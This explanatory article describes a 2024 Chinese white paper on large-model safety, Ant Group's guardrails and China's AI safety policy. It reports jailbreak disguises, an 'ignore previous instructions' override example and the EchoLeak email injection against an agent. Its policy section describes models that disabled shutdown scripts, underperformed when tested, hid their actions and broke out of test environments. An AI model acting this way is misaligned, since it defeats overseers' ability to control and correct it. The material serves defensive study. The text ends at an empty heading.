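# Large Model Safety Practice (2024): the white paper by Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory and Ant Group

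## The white paper and the framework it proposes

*Large Model Safety Practice (2024)* (大模型安全实践（2024）) is a white paper on how to run services built on large AI models without harming the people who use them or the organisations that offer them. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a big pretrained AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots. Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory, Ant Group and other authors released the white paper on 5 July 2024 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It is mainly useful to deployers, the organisations that offer a service built on a large model, whether or not they trained the model. The white paper sets three aims for such services (security, reliability and controllability), describes ways to test and defend the services, reports cases from finance, healthcare and government, and ends with a five-part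 proposal for governance.

Searches by title have not found the full Chinese text, so this account relies on AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024), an English summary of Ant Group's own release notice. The summary is about a page long and does not define many of the items it lists.

Shanghai's yearly conference, hosted by the city and several ministries, is part trade fair and part diplomatic gathering. *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024) reports that more than 500 companies exhibited in 2024 and that 100 large models were launched at the event. A document on how to deploy such models had an obvious audience there.

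### The authors

Tsinghua, in Beijing, is one of China's leading universities. AntTech quotes Li Qi, an associate professor there, who describes large-model security as a field in its infancy, where many companies are adapting what they already know about protecting data and computer systems. AntTech names institutions but no individual authors, so it is unclear whether Li wrote any of the white paper.

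The research interests of Zhongguancun Laboratory, also in Beijing, include the security of the AI supply chain, which consists of the data, models, software and computing power that go into a finished system. 大众新闻's *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief scientist, Yun Xiaochun, argued in September 2026 that people who check this chain should watch how its parts change as well as what they are.

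Ant Group is the financial technology company behind the payment app Alipay. China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) mentions the company's own large model, BaiLing. Wang Weiqiang, chief scientist of the company's Security Lab, gave a keynote on trustworthy large-model applications. AntTech's notice lists the remaining co-authors only as "others".

All three institutions behind the white paper also help write China's official standards. A version of the country's safety requirements for generative AI services, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Zhongguancun Laboratory and Tsinghua among its drafters. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists the laboratory and Ant Group among the drafters of a later standard on the same subject. The white paper's main technical example is Ant Tianjian, Ant Group's own product for testing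 and defending models.

The white paper can be confused with another that Ant Group co-wrote that year under nearly the same title. AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024) announces that other paper, which covers evaluation methods and which Ant's Security Lab wrote with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

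### One Chinese word, two English ones

AntTech translates the title with "Security", but "Safety" would be just as correct. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both preventing a system from causing harm and protecting it from attackers.

Chinese institutions translate 安全 inconsistently, sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security". On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it is "safety" in the title and part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. *Large Model Safety and Practice from Multiple Perspectives*, a Chinese journal paper, has "safety" in its English title and "security" in its abstract. The English title of a set of voluntary industry commitments from 2025, as reproduced by secrss (2025), uses both words, "Security and Safety".

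Some Chinese engineers do distinguish safety from security. *On large language models safety, security, and privacy* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts toxic, biased and invented output under safety and deliberate attacks under security, and it treats privacy separately. The white paper instead puts invented output under reliability, and both harmful content and stolen data under security.

The three aims repeat, in order, the first three of four qualities in a governance initiative that Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. In the wording quoted by CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), the first quality is *anquanxing*, the quality of being *anquan*. If the white paper kept that wording, as seems likely, its title and the first of its three parts both use *anquan*. The link is lost in English, which has "safety" in the title and "security" for the first aim. English readers are likely to take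 "security" to mean protection against hackers and stolen passwords, but the white paper puts ethics under it.

The word "safety" can mislead, since the Chinese term also has a political sense. Ten days after the launch, the Communist Party's Central Committee opened its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national priorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the committee classed AI safety there as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity and natural disasters. Chinese specialists also disagree about the term's scope. Tsinghua AIIG's *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）*, a consultation draft on global AI governance, expects no early agreement on what "safe and trustworthy" means. The open questions include whether it concerns threats to human survival or more ordinary risks, and whether it concerns dangers in the AI system itself or dangers from what people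 do with it.

### The three aims

AntTech lists six things to protect under security: data, model, system, content, cognition and ethics. The notice doesn't define them, so readers have to infer their likely meaning from ordinary usage and other Chinese documents of the time.

Data security requires a deployer to keep personal records from leaking, whether through a break-in or the model's own answers, and model security requires it to keep outsiders from stealing the model or tampering with it. "System" presumably means the software and hardware around the model. The Chinese security firm 360 audited open-source programs for running and building on large models and found nearly 40 vulnerabilities. Several of those in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, let an attacker remotely execute code on the machine, even if the model itself behaves well.

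Content safety covers more in China than the English phrase suggests. *LLM应用安全探索*, a slide deck by 高 from the security team of the search company Baidu, quotes Article 4 of China's rules for generative AI services, which bars violent and obscene output and harmful false information. The article also bars output that incites people to subvert state power, overturn the socialist system or split the country, and it requires services to uphold "core socialist values". A deployer in China that claims its content is secure is therefore also claiming that its chatbot stays within political limits.

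The same article gives some substance to "ethics" by requiring providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, occupation and health, starting with the choice of training data. "Cognition" is the least clear of the six, and most likely means the effect on what people believe and how they judge. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) appeared two months after the white paper, and the consultancy Asia Growth Partners describes it as covering risks in a "cognitive" and an "ethical" domain, so the two terms were evidently in use together at the time. It is hard to see how a hospital or a bank would prove that it had protected anyone's cognition, because there is no equivalent of a data leak test for slow changes in what customers believe.

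Reliability means that outputs are consistent, accurate and truthful. A consistent model gives the same answer however the customer words the question, and an accurate one gives answers that match the facts. Truthfulness overlaps with accuracy but seems to be mainly about avoiding hallucination, where a model presents something false or unsupported as fact, such as a reference to a nonexistent article. A deployer can measure reliability more easily than the other two aims. It can collect questions with known answers, ask each in several wordings, and count the errors and contradictions.

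Controllability means that people can understand what the system does and can intervene. Intervening requires someone with the authority and the technical means to stop an answer, reverse an action or switch the service off. Understanding is harder, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model produced a particular sentence. A deployer could still provide weaker evidence, such as a record of which documents the model used and which actions it took.

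The aim has grown since 2024, because models now act as agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which Chen Liang, the chief technology officer of Ant Group's security division, set out the questions for such systems. He asked whether the agent understands what the user really wants and stays within what the user authorised, and whether people can control the process and trace the result afterwards. Chen points out that a user may not be present when an agent completes a payment, which removes the most natural moment for a person to step in. TC260 now lists preventing loss of control among its governance principles, and asks in the preface to its 2026 framework whether self-improving AI could advance beyond what people can foresee. AntTech's one-line definition of controllability is broad enough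 to cover these concerns, but its cases come from a time of chatbots and assistants.

### One chatbot, three failures

The three aims are easier to tell apart in a single service. For example, a bank might put a chatbot in its app to answer questions about accounts and make small changes, such as raising or lowering a card limit.

A fraudster writes to the chatbot, poses as a member of the bank's technical staff, and asks for the last five payments of a named customer, which the chatbot supplies. This is a security failure, because the data went to the wrong person. Every payment on the list is correct, so a team that measures only reliability would score this as a good answer. The bank's controls were also in order, since the log recorded exactly what happened and an employee could have cut the conversation off.

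Next, a pensioner asks what it costs to close a one-year deposit early. The chatbot answers that it costs nothing, but the customer will lose most of the interest. Nobody attacked the bank, no data leaked, and the answer is not offensive or illegal in itself. Staff could read the exchange and correct it, if they had any reason to look. Finding the error requires checking the answer against the bank's actual terms, which is part of reliability.

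The chatbot then lowers a customer's card limit after a run of unusual payments, as the bank's rules require, and truthfully tells the customer that the limit has changed. The service is secure, because no outsider is involved, and reliable, because the chatbot followed the rules and reported the change accurately. Controllability is meant to address the remaining problem, which is that the branch cannot find out which payments triggered the change and no employee can restore the limit before the customer's hotel bill is due.

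Real failures often involve more than one of the three aims. If someone slips a false page about fees into the chatbot's reference documents, the pensioner gets a wrong answer because of an attack, and the bank needs both its security and its reliability people to find out why. Engineers still measure the aims separately. Ant Group's newer guardrail, SingProbe, is a detector that works inside a model as it writes. It separately scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of hallucination, according to 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026).

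There is also evidence that the aims can conflict. In July 2026 a Chinese data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a test of 38 models on 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. 沈 (2026) reports in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* that 80.5% of the models' answers were fairly reliable, and 55.1% combined high reliability with a high risk of misuse. A correct answer is worse than a wrong one when the person asking means harm, so a deployer that improves accuracy across the board without working on what its model refuses may make the service more dangerous.

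### Five parts of governance

*Large Model Safety Practice (2024)* closes with a framework that would spread this work beyond deployers. AntTech calls it "five-dimensional" and lists five headings: government regulation, ecosystem cultivation, corporate self-discipline, talent development, and testing and verification. AntTech does not describe the duties under each heading, but it is fairly clear who would have to act, and Chinese practice supplies examples.

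Regulators write binding rules and enforce them. The rules for generative AI services already require providers to keep their services safe and stable, and to stop generating and transmitting illegal content promptly once they find it. Self-discipline covers what companies promise beyond that. Ant Group, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were among the first signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of December 2024. Such promises have little effect unless someone checks whether companies keep them. CAICT, the state research institute that led the 2025 version, has said it will follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing.

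"Ecosystem cultivation" is a stock phrase of Chinese industrial policy, and here it probably means building shared tools and norms that no single company would pay for. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) describes one example, the open-source safety initiative for large models that CAICT launched in July 2025 with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. Ant Group's decision to publish SingProbe's code, models and benchmark is another example, since it lets a small deployer add the detector to an open model instead of inventing one. Talent development would fall to universities and employers. Li Qi's remark about companies borrowing from older kinds of security work explains the need for it, since an engineer who knows how to close a network port does not necessarily know how to test whether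 a model will give bad advice about a deposit.

The other parts of the framework depend on testing and verification, since a regulator or customer can do little with a promise that nobody has checked. In the 2026 test of 38 models, the results depended heavily on the test method. Direct harmful requests succeeded 7.6% of the time, but the rate rose to 53.8% when the testers wrapped requests in an invented scenario and added examples to lead the model on. A deployer that tried only direct requests would have underestimated the risk. The testers recommend continual red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and repeated retests, because both the attacks and the models change quickly. They also want companies, testing bodies, regulators and subject experts to share the work. AntTech's summary does not specify whether the tester must be independent of the company whose model is under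 test, or who has to act when a model fails.

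## How the framework is put into practice: tests, filters and three cases

AntTech reports that by July 2024 more than 20 outside institutions in finance, healthcare and government had adopted Ant Tianjian (蚁天鉴), the white paper's main example, but it does not explain how the product works. In 2026, Ant's AI Security Lab published more detailed technical papers on three newer guardrails (detectors that block or correct unsafe inputs and outputs): SingGuard, SingGuard-NSFA and SingProbe. The keynote speaker, Wang Weiqiang, is among the supervisors of the first two. The papers show how the same company approaches the work and include figures, but they don't describe Ant Tianjian as it stood in 2024.

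### Cleaning the data

A deployer that trains or fine-tunes a model first cleans the training data. It removes personal records, duplicates and illegal text, and corrects or discards mislabeled examples. A deployer that rents a finished model can clean only what it adds, such as reference documents.

Ant's best account of this step concerns the training data for a guardrail. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He, Li and colleagues (2026) started with public safety datasets, which define "unsafe" in different ways, and mapped all the labels onto one scheme. A language model checked each mapping, and several models relabelled the doubtful examples. If the models disagreed on whether an example was safe, the team threw it out. If they disagreed only on the type of risk, the team set it aside as a hard case. The final set had about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images.

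This process matched human reviewers' safety labels more than 90% of the time. Nearly one label in ten could still be wrong, and a vote among models cannot correct a mistake they all make.

Poor training data often produces a filter that reacts to words instead of intent. Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, tried to prevent this by generating pairs of attacks and harmless requests with similar wording. In one pair, the attacker tells the model to ignore all its previous instructions, and the ordinary user asks it to ignore the last question and change the subject. A useful customer service filter needs to block the first request and allow the second.

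### Red teaming the model

Before launch, testers attack the model to see which attacks work. People can write the attacks by hand, which tends to produce more inventive ones, or a second model can generate them in bulk. Ant's lab uses a model that produces harmful prompts on demand. Testers also choose how to disguise the attacks. They can use a role-play, a story, text hidden in a picture, or a harmless picture and a harmless question that become dangerous when combined.

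Bai and colleagues also ran several detectors on their own benchmark and found that disguising the attacks changed the results. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 97% of the harmful cases in the main set of images with text, but only 27% in the set of disguised attacks. The largest and smallest versions of SingGuard each caught 92% of the disguised attacks, while the middle one caught 67%. A deployer therefore can't assume that a bigger version of a filter is safer, and has to test the version it will run. The team trained SingGuard on similar attacks, which probably inflated its scores.

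### Filtering requests and answers

Once the service is live, one filter can check the user's request before the model answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. Both are useful because an innocent-looking request can produce a dangerous answer, and the model may properly refuse a harmful request.

The SingGuard filter takes 0.43 seconds per item in its fast mode and 7.28 seconds when it reasons through each rule in turn. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the first judgement is uncertain, averages 0.67 seconds.

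SingGuard also accepts new rules in plain language, so a bank could ban its chatbot from recommending individual shares without retraining the filter. But the filter doesn't follow new rules reliably. Bai and colleagues tested it on 2,000 cases with altered rules, and the slow mode gave the right verdict in 74%, against 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B. When a new rule banned something the old rules allowed, the slow mode was right only 57% of the time, so the bank would need to test its ban before relying on it.

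The deployer also has to decide how readily the filter should flag queries. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. It stops 950 harmful queries, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags, about 9%, are correct. The table compares this filter with two other hypothetical ones on the same traffic.

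| Harmful queries caught | Harmless queries flagged | Harmful queries missed | Total blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 10,940 | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 500 | 10,490 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,949 | 49% |

A company that advertised its number of blocked attacks could report almost the same total with the first filter as with the second, although the second lets through ten times as many harmful queries. The third filter is the best of the three and has by far the lowest total. The total would also rise if more people attacked the service, even if more attacks also got through. To judge a filter, a customer needs to know what share of harmful queries it misses and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Measuring these shares requires a test set with known answers.

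Real filters can do much worse than the imaginary one in the first row. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tested SingProbe at the University of California San Diego on 813 unsafe answers. Set to flag at most 1% of safe answers, it caught 48.5% of the unsafe ones, and at 5% it caught 71.8%. A separate guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team caught 61.0% and 84.7% at the same settings. The researchers were presenting a rival method, and they ran SingProbe on a very small language model. Ant's own tests suggest that SingProbe works better on larger ones.

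Ant's own results also reflect the rarity of harmful content. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group's Sing Team, 2026) measured the detector with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a filter catches most harmful items and most of its flags are right. On the XSTest benchmark, SingProbe scored 0.89 on prepared answers but 0.54 on answers the model wrote freely during the test. The team attributes the low live scores largely to the small number of unsafe answers, which means a few false alarms can lower F1 sharply. Instead of human labels, the live test also used a majority vote of three other detectors as the truth.

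SingProbe flagged only 0.08% of ordinary mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. That is encouraging, but such questions rarely resemble requests for help with a crime. Pharmacy customers' legitimate questions about overdoses would be a harder test.

### Checking answers against trusted sources

A safety filter would let through the bank chatbot's wrong answer about closing a deposit early. To catch such errors, the system retrieves the relevant passage from a trusted source, compares the answer with it, and withholds or rewrites anything the passage does not support. If no such passage exists, the deployer must decide whether the chatbot should refuse to answer, warn the customer or pass the question to an employee.

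AntTech mentions "consistency checks" for Ant's finance assistant, which could mean comparing the model's answers with a source or simply asking the model the same question several times and comparing its answers. Repeated questioning misses any error that the model makes every time. Comparison with a source fails if the source is out of date, and the failure is hard to notice because the answer still passes the check. A month after the white paper, Ant Group presented a framework that included knowledge and feedback alongside data and collaboration, according to AntTech's *DKCF Trustworthy Framework for Large Model Applications and AI Security Practices*.

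SingProbe is designed to detect hallucination without looking anything up. The Sing Team measured how often it gave a wrong answer a higher risk score than a correct one, where guessing would achieve 50%. On answers that Ant's larger test model wrote freely, the average over seven sets of questions was 73%, with 86% on questions about a given text and 49% on a set of reasoning puzzles. A deployer could use such a score to decide which answers to look up first, but not as a replacement for looking them up.

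### Monitoring and correcting

Monitoring can be as simple as keeping logs, having staff read a sample of conversations, and adding each failure to the next round of tests, but this finds problems after the customer has seen them. A streaming guardrail checks the answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it before it is finished.

SingProbe does this with numbers that the model has already computed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. SingProbe feeds the hidden states from three layers to a small classifier, which updates its scores for intent, safety and hallucination after every token. This adds little delay because no second model has to read the text again. The Sing Team measured an added delay of less than 0.5% per token. Zibakhsh and colleagues found 1.2% to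 1.7% on their small model, where a separate guard model of equal size added 84% to 89%.

The signals can also give some warning before anything harmful appears. The Sing Team took 500 partial answers that were still safe and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe for the partial answers with the lowest risk scores, compared with 43% for those with the highest.

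Correcting an answer is much harder than stopping it. The same team built a medical version, SingProbe-Med, which monitors a medical model and steers its choice of words when the risk looks high. It steers the model away from words that a second copy, trained on medical errors, tends to choose. The detector caught 51.7% of harmful answers when false alarms were limited to 10%, and 12% when they were limited to 1%. The steering turned 12.6% of the model's erroneous answers into safe ones and about another 12.5% into answers that the judges marked uncertain. It also spoiled 1.8% of the answers that were already safe.

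SingProbe-Med's flags were right more than 90% of the time, but about 70% of the test answers were harmful, judging by the team's figures. If harmful answers are far rarer in a hospital, a much larger share of the flags would be false.

### The three cases

AntTech describes three services that use these methods. The finance case is ZhiXiaoBao, Ant's own AI assistant. Its safeguards cover the model's training, runtime risks, a general risk assessment and conversations with users. Besides the consistency checks, they include "financial value alignment", which AntTech doesn't define. It may mean that the assistant should not push customers towards unsuitable products. The description includes no measured results.

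At Shanghai First People's Hospital, staff use Ant Tianjian's protective technology to keep generated content medically safe and up to professional standards, and to protect patients' privacy. AntTech claims that this "eliminates" critical risks, but again gives no measurement. The claim is hard to take at face value, because two years later Ant's lab could fully repair only about one in eight erroneous medical answers with SingProbe-Med, though on a different system and a test set full of errors. A hospital can also reduce risk in other ways, such as restricting which questions the assistant answers, but AntTech doesn't mention any such limits.

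GanFutong, the government case, is an assistant for public services in Jiangxi province. It recognises what users want across a wide range of requests, asks them questions, and has safety measures on the device. Its "security shield" covers hundreds of kinds of content risk and can supposedly handle up to 500,000 concurrent attacks.

This is the only performance figure in the three cases, and its meaning is unclear, because half a million simultaneous attacks on one provincial service would be extraordinary. The Chinese text may have used 并发, an engineering term for requests that a system handles at the same time, in which case the number describes traffic capacity. It could also be a garbled count of attacks in a test. Either way, it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. The count of 20 adopters is easier to understand, but it doesn't show that Ant Tianjian protected them. Both numbers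 come from the English summary alone.

AntTech gives no test set, baseline or error rate for any of the three cases, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards improved the services, or by how much. The full white paper may contain such results.

### When the model acts and pays

According to AntTech, the white paper acknowledged that existing tests focused on content and that complex agents would be harder to assess. An agent can read files, run programs and spend money, so an attacker can use it to do harm without making it say anything offensive. Li and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential documents without the user noticing.

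SingGuard-NSFA, short for "Not Secure For Agents", looks for such attacks. It covers 185 variants, including password theft, tool misuse and requests that waste computing power. Its fast mode takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per message, so it can check a request before the agent acts on it. A slower mode takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds and writes out its reasons for staff to review afterwards.

The largest version achieved an F1 of 0.97 on user requests in the team's own benchmark and 0.91 on requests adapted from five public collections. On the public requests, it caught 97.6% of the attacks, and 85.8% of the requests it flagged were attacks, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless requests. Those harmless requests came from collections of attacks and may look more suspicious than everyday ones, but even on the team's own benchmark it flagged about 4% of harmless requests. At that rate, the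 service in the illustration would raise about 42,000 false alarms a day.

The team acknowledges that SingGuard-NSFA has a more basic limit. It judges one piece of text at a time, so it can't detect an attacker who gradually changes the agent's goal over a long conversation, or a chain of tool errors that builds up step by step.

This limit is more serious when an agent can make payments. An instruction to send 3,000 yuan to a certain account may come from the user or from a web page that the agent has just read. The wording can be identical, so a filter that checks only the text cannot tell who gave the instruction. The payment system therefore has to check the amount and the recipient against what the user authorised before it sends the money. A service can delete a bad sentence, but it may be unable to recover a transfer. False alarms also matter more here, since a wrongly blocked payment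 can leave rent or a hospital bill unpaid.

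## Its place among Chinese AI safety rules and reports

### The origin of the three aims

The white paper's three aims come from official language that is older than ChatGPT. In October 2018 Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and said that China must ensure AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the state media report. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) adds a fourth quality, calling for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which came out of the same conference as the white paper, lists the same four. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) still uses the original three, closing with experts' hopes for AI that is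 safe, reliable and controllable.

A company that builds a white paper around these words is presenting its work as part of government policy. Neither Xi's speech nor the Initiative defines the words, so the co-authors were largely free to interpret them in engineering terms.

Fairness is the only quality that did not become an aim. AntTech lists it among the properties the three aims should strengthen, along with robustness, explainability, privacy and value alignment. This demotion is noticeable in a paper aimed partly at banks, because a lending assistant could be secure and consistent and still treat applicants unequally, although Chinese law bans such discrimination anyway.

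### What the law already required

In July 2024 the main binding rules were the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. They set political limits and ban discrimination. They also require providers to obtain training data lawfully, protect what users type in, label generated images and videos, and handle complaints. Providers that find illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Providers of services that could sway public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

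TC260 set numerical thresholds for these duties in February 2024, in the basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The provider must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and culture. A pass means less if the provider writes easy questions.

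The later national standard on the same subject, in force since November 2025, has requirements for training data, the model and safety measures. Under it, providers should check their data, test what the model generates, monitor what users enter and reassess the service after important updates. The standard is formally a recommended one. The legal duty comes from the Measures, and the standard describes how providers can show that they have met that duty.

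These rules treat the bank chatbot's three failures differently. Disclosing a customer's payments to a fraudster would breach both the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and the Measures. The wrong answer about closing a deposit is not necessarily a violation, because the Measures require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable but set no general error rate. For the lowered card limit, the 2021 law lets customers demand an explanation if an automated decision seriously affects them, but it doesn't specify how the bank should build a system that can supply one.

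The white paper therefore mostly adds methods for checking answers for consistency, keeping people able to intervene, and testing the whole service. It creates no new duties. Its advice probably matters most for internal tools, because the Measures cover only services offered to the public. An assistant used only by a hospital's own doctors falls outside the Measures, though medical regulations still apply.

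### Similar reports of the time

Chinese companies were publishing a lot of such advice. In December 2023, CAICT and the AI company SenseTime had published a report on large models organised around trustworthiness rather than safety.

*Large Model Safety and Practice from Multiple Perspectives*, from the model developer Zhipu, followed in May 2024. It looks at overall trends in large-model safety from the angles of social relations and technical use. Its practical programme is to build benchmarks that test a model's safety, align the model with human values, and put a protective system around the online service. A deployer that rents a finished model can build the benchmarks and the protective system, but has little control over the alignment.

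More than thirty organisations worked on Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024). Its framework for the safety of the model itself has four parts: goals, attributes, things to protect and protective measures. The report also covers using large models to defend computer networks, which AntTech's summary of the white paper doesn't mention.

Ant's other 2024 white paper, on security assessment, is narrower. According to AntTech, it reviews model risks, ethical concerns and evaluation methods as a guide for researchers, policymakers and companies. It would help a deployer measure a model's faults, while *Large Model Safety Practice (2024)* also covers how to handle them in a live service.

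Ant and CAICT released a joint framework report in September 2024, within about two months of the white paper. AntTech's *Large Model Industry Trustworthy Application Framework Research Report* (2024) announces the joint report, which covers the use of large models in demanding sectors such as finance and healthcare, two of the white paper's three sectors.

These reports all treat harmful content, invented facts and deliberate attacks as parts of one problem, and they propose testing and technical defences as the solution. A company that sells models or protection for them contributed to each report, usually alongside a state research institute. These companies have practical experience, but also a reason to recommend what they sell. The white paper is unusual in using the three official aims as its outline and linking them to named services in finance, healthcare and government.

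No record shows whether the white paper influenced anyone. Title searches have found no later document that cites it, although they would miss an entry in a reference list. CAICT, the body most likely to build on it, proposed a different sequence in its risk report of December 2024, in which a company sets up its governance, then identifies, assesses and responds to risks. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT names only its own earlier publications as the basis for the work.

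According to CCTV News, TC260's 2026 framework divides responsibility among government, companies, industry bodies, the public and international partners. Its slight resemblance to the white paper's five-part proposal is weak evidence of borrowing, because such lists are common in Chinese policy and TC260's leaves out talent development.

### Growing attention to severe risks

Official concern about extreme dangers predates the white paper. In its February 2024 requirements, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also mentioned models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these abilities, so a provider could meet every numerical threshold without checking whether its model had them.

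TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework that September to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* highlighted the framework's coverage of frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that acquires resources on its own and tries to take control from people.

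The framework has changed every year since. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes version 2.0 of September 2025 as a move from keeping a static list of risks to managing a system through its whole life. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that version 1.0 concentrated on flaws in AI and dangers in its use, and that version 2.0 dealt more with wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. Wen said version 3.0 turned to agents because what they do on a computer can now have consequences in the physical world.

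TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework describes reported cases of models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models reportedly detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and some broke out of a test environment into real external systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges both the value of safety tests and people's ability to control and interrupt AI. It wants researchers to work towards shared principles on catastrophic risks.

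Version 3.0 also has separate guidelines for organisations that build AI applications and for those that run them, plus an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Deployers looking for general guidance in 2026 therefore have a newer official text and less need for the white paper.

None of the three versions is law. Wen calls the latest a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, and suggests that following it may also win customers' trust. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator uses these yearly updates to keep its influence while avoiding new binding laws. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, but the change created no new obligations for AI developers, according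 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the regulator, told CCTV News that China still lacks regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. The lack of guardrail testing matters for products like Ant Tianjian, whose buyers have few independent results to go by.

The industry's own commitments moved in the same direction, but less far. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added international cooperation and frontier risks to the commitments of December 2024. Signatories promise to name a person responsible for safety, have a team attack each model before its release or update, disclose the model's limits, and study how people might misuse AI in high-risk areas. Each company sets its own risk baseline, and the framework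 has no threshold at which a company must hold back a model. The seven commitments don't mention loss of control.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs its own tests of leading models from China and abroad. Its monitoring platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an early summary of the results, reported that the highest risk index had risen over a year in all four areas, including by 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. But the risk indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those of the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families spiked early and then declined.

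Concordia AI (2026) found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so part of the rise may come from a change in method. Even so, these measurements give Chinese regulators and companies a comparison of models by an organization that didn't build them, which the voluntary commitments don't provide.

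### Two readings of "controllable"

In its ordinary sense, the word means everyday control by staff, which fits AntTech's definition and the white paper's cases. The other sense concerns AI that resists or escapes such control. AntTech's summary comes close to this second sense only once, where it names artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) as a future challenge for testing.

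The Global AI Governance Initiative's call for human control could refer to a badly supervised chatbot or to a machine that takes over. In one sentence of the initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. Senior leaders have been similarly ambiguous. Premier Li Qiang argued at the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and Xi said much the same in Washington in September 2026.

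Many Chinese policymakers seem closer to the ordinary reading. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI takes the stronger reading seriously enough to measure the risk, and TC260 has moved towards that reading with its passage on models that refuse to shut down.

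Beijing has accepted that danger but has not supported a slowdown. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the foreign ministry dismissed American AI leaders' proposals to slow development as "fearmongering" in the same month that Xi called for human control.

A deployer needs different evidence for each reading. Good logs and an employee who can stop the chatbot are enough for the first. The second requires some assurance that the model will not evade the stop command or behave well only during testing. Few banks or hospitals could establish that themselves, so most would have to rely on the model's developer or an outside tester.

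## How it compares with Western industry frameworks

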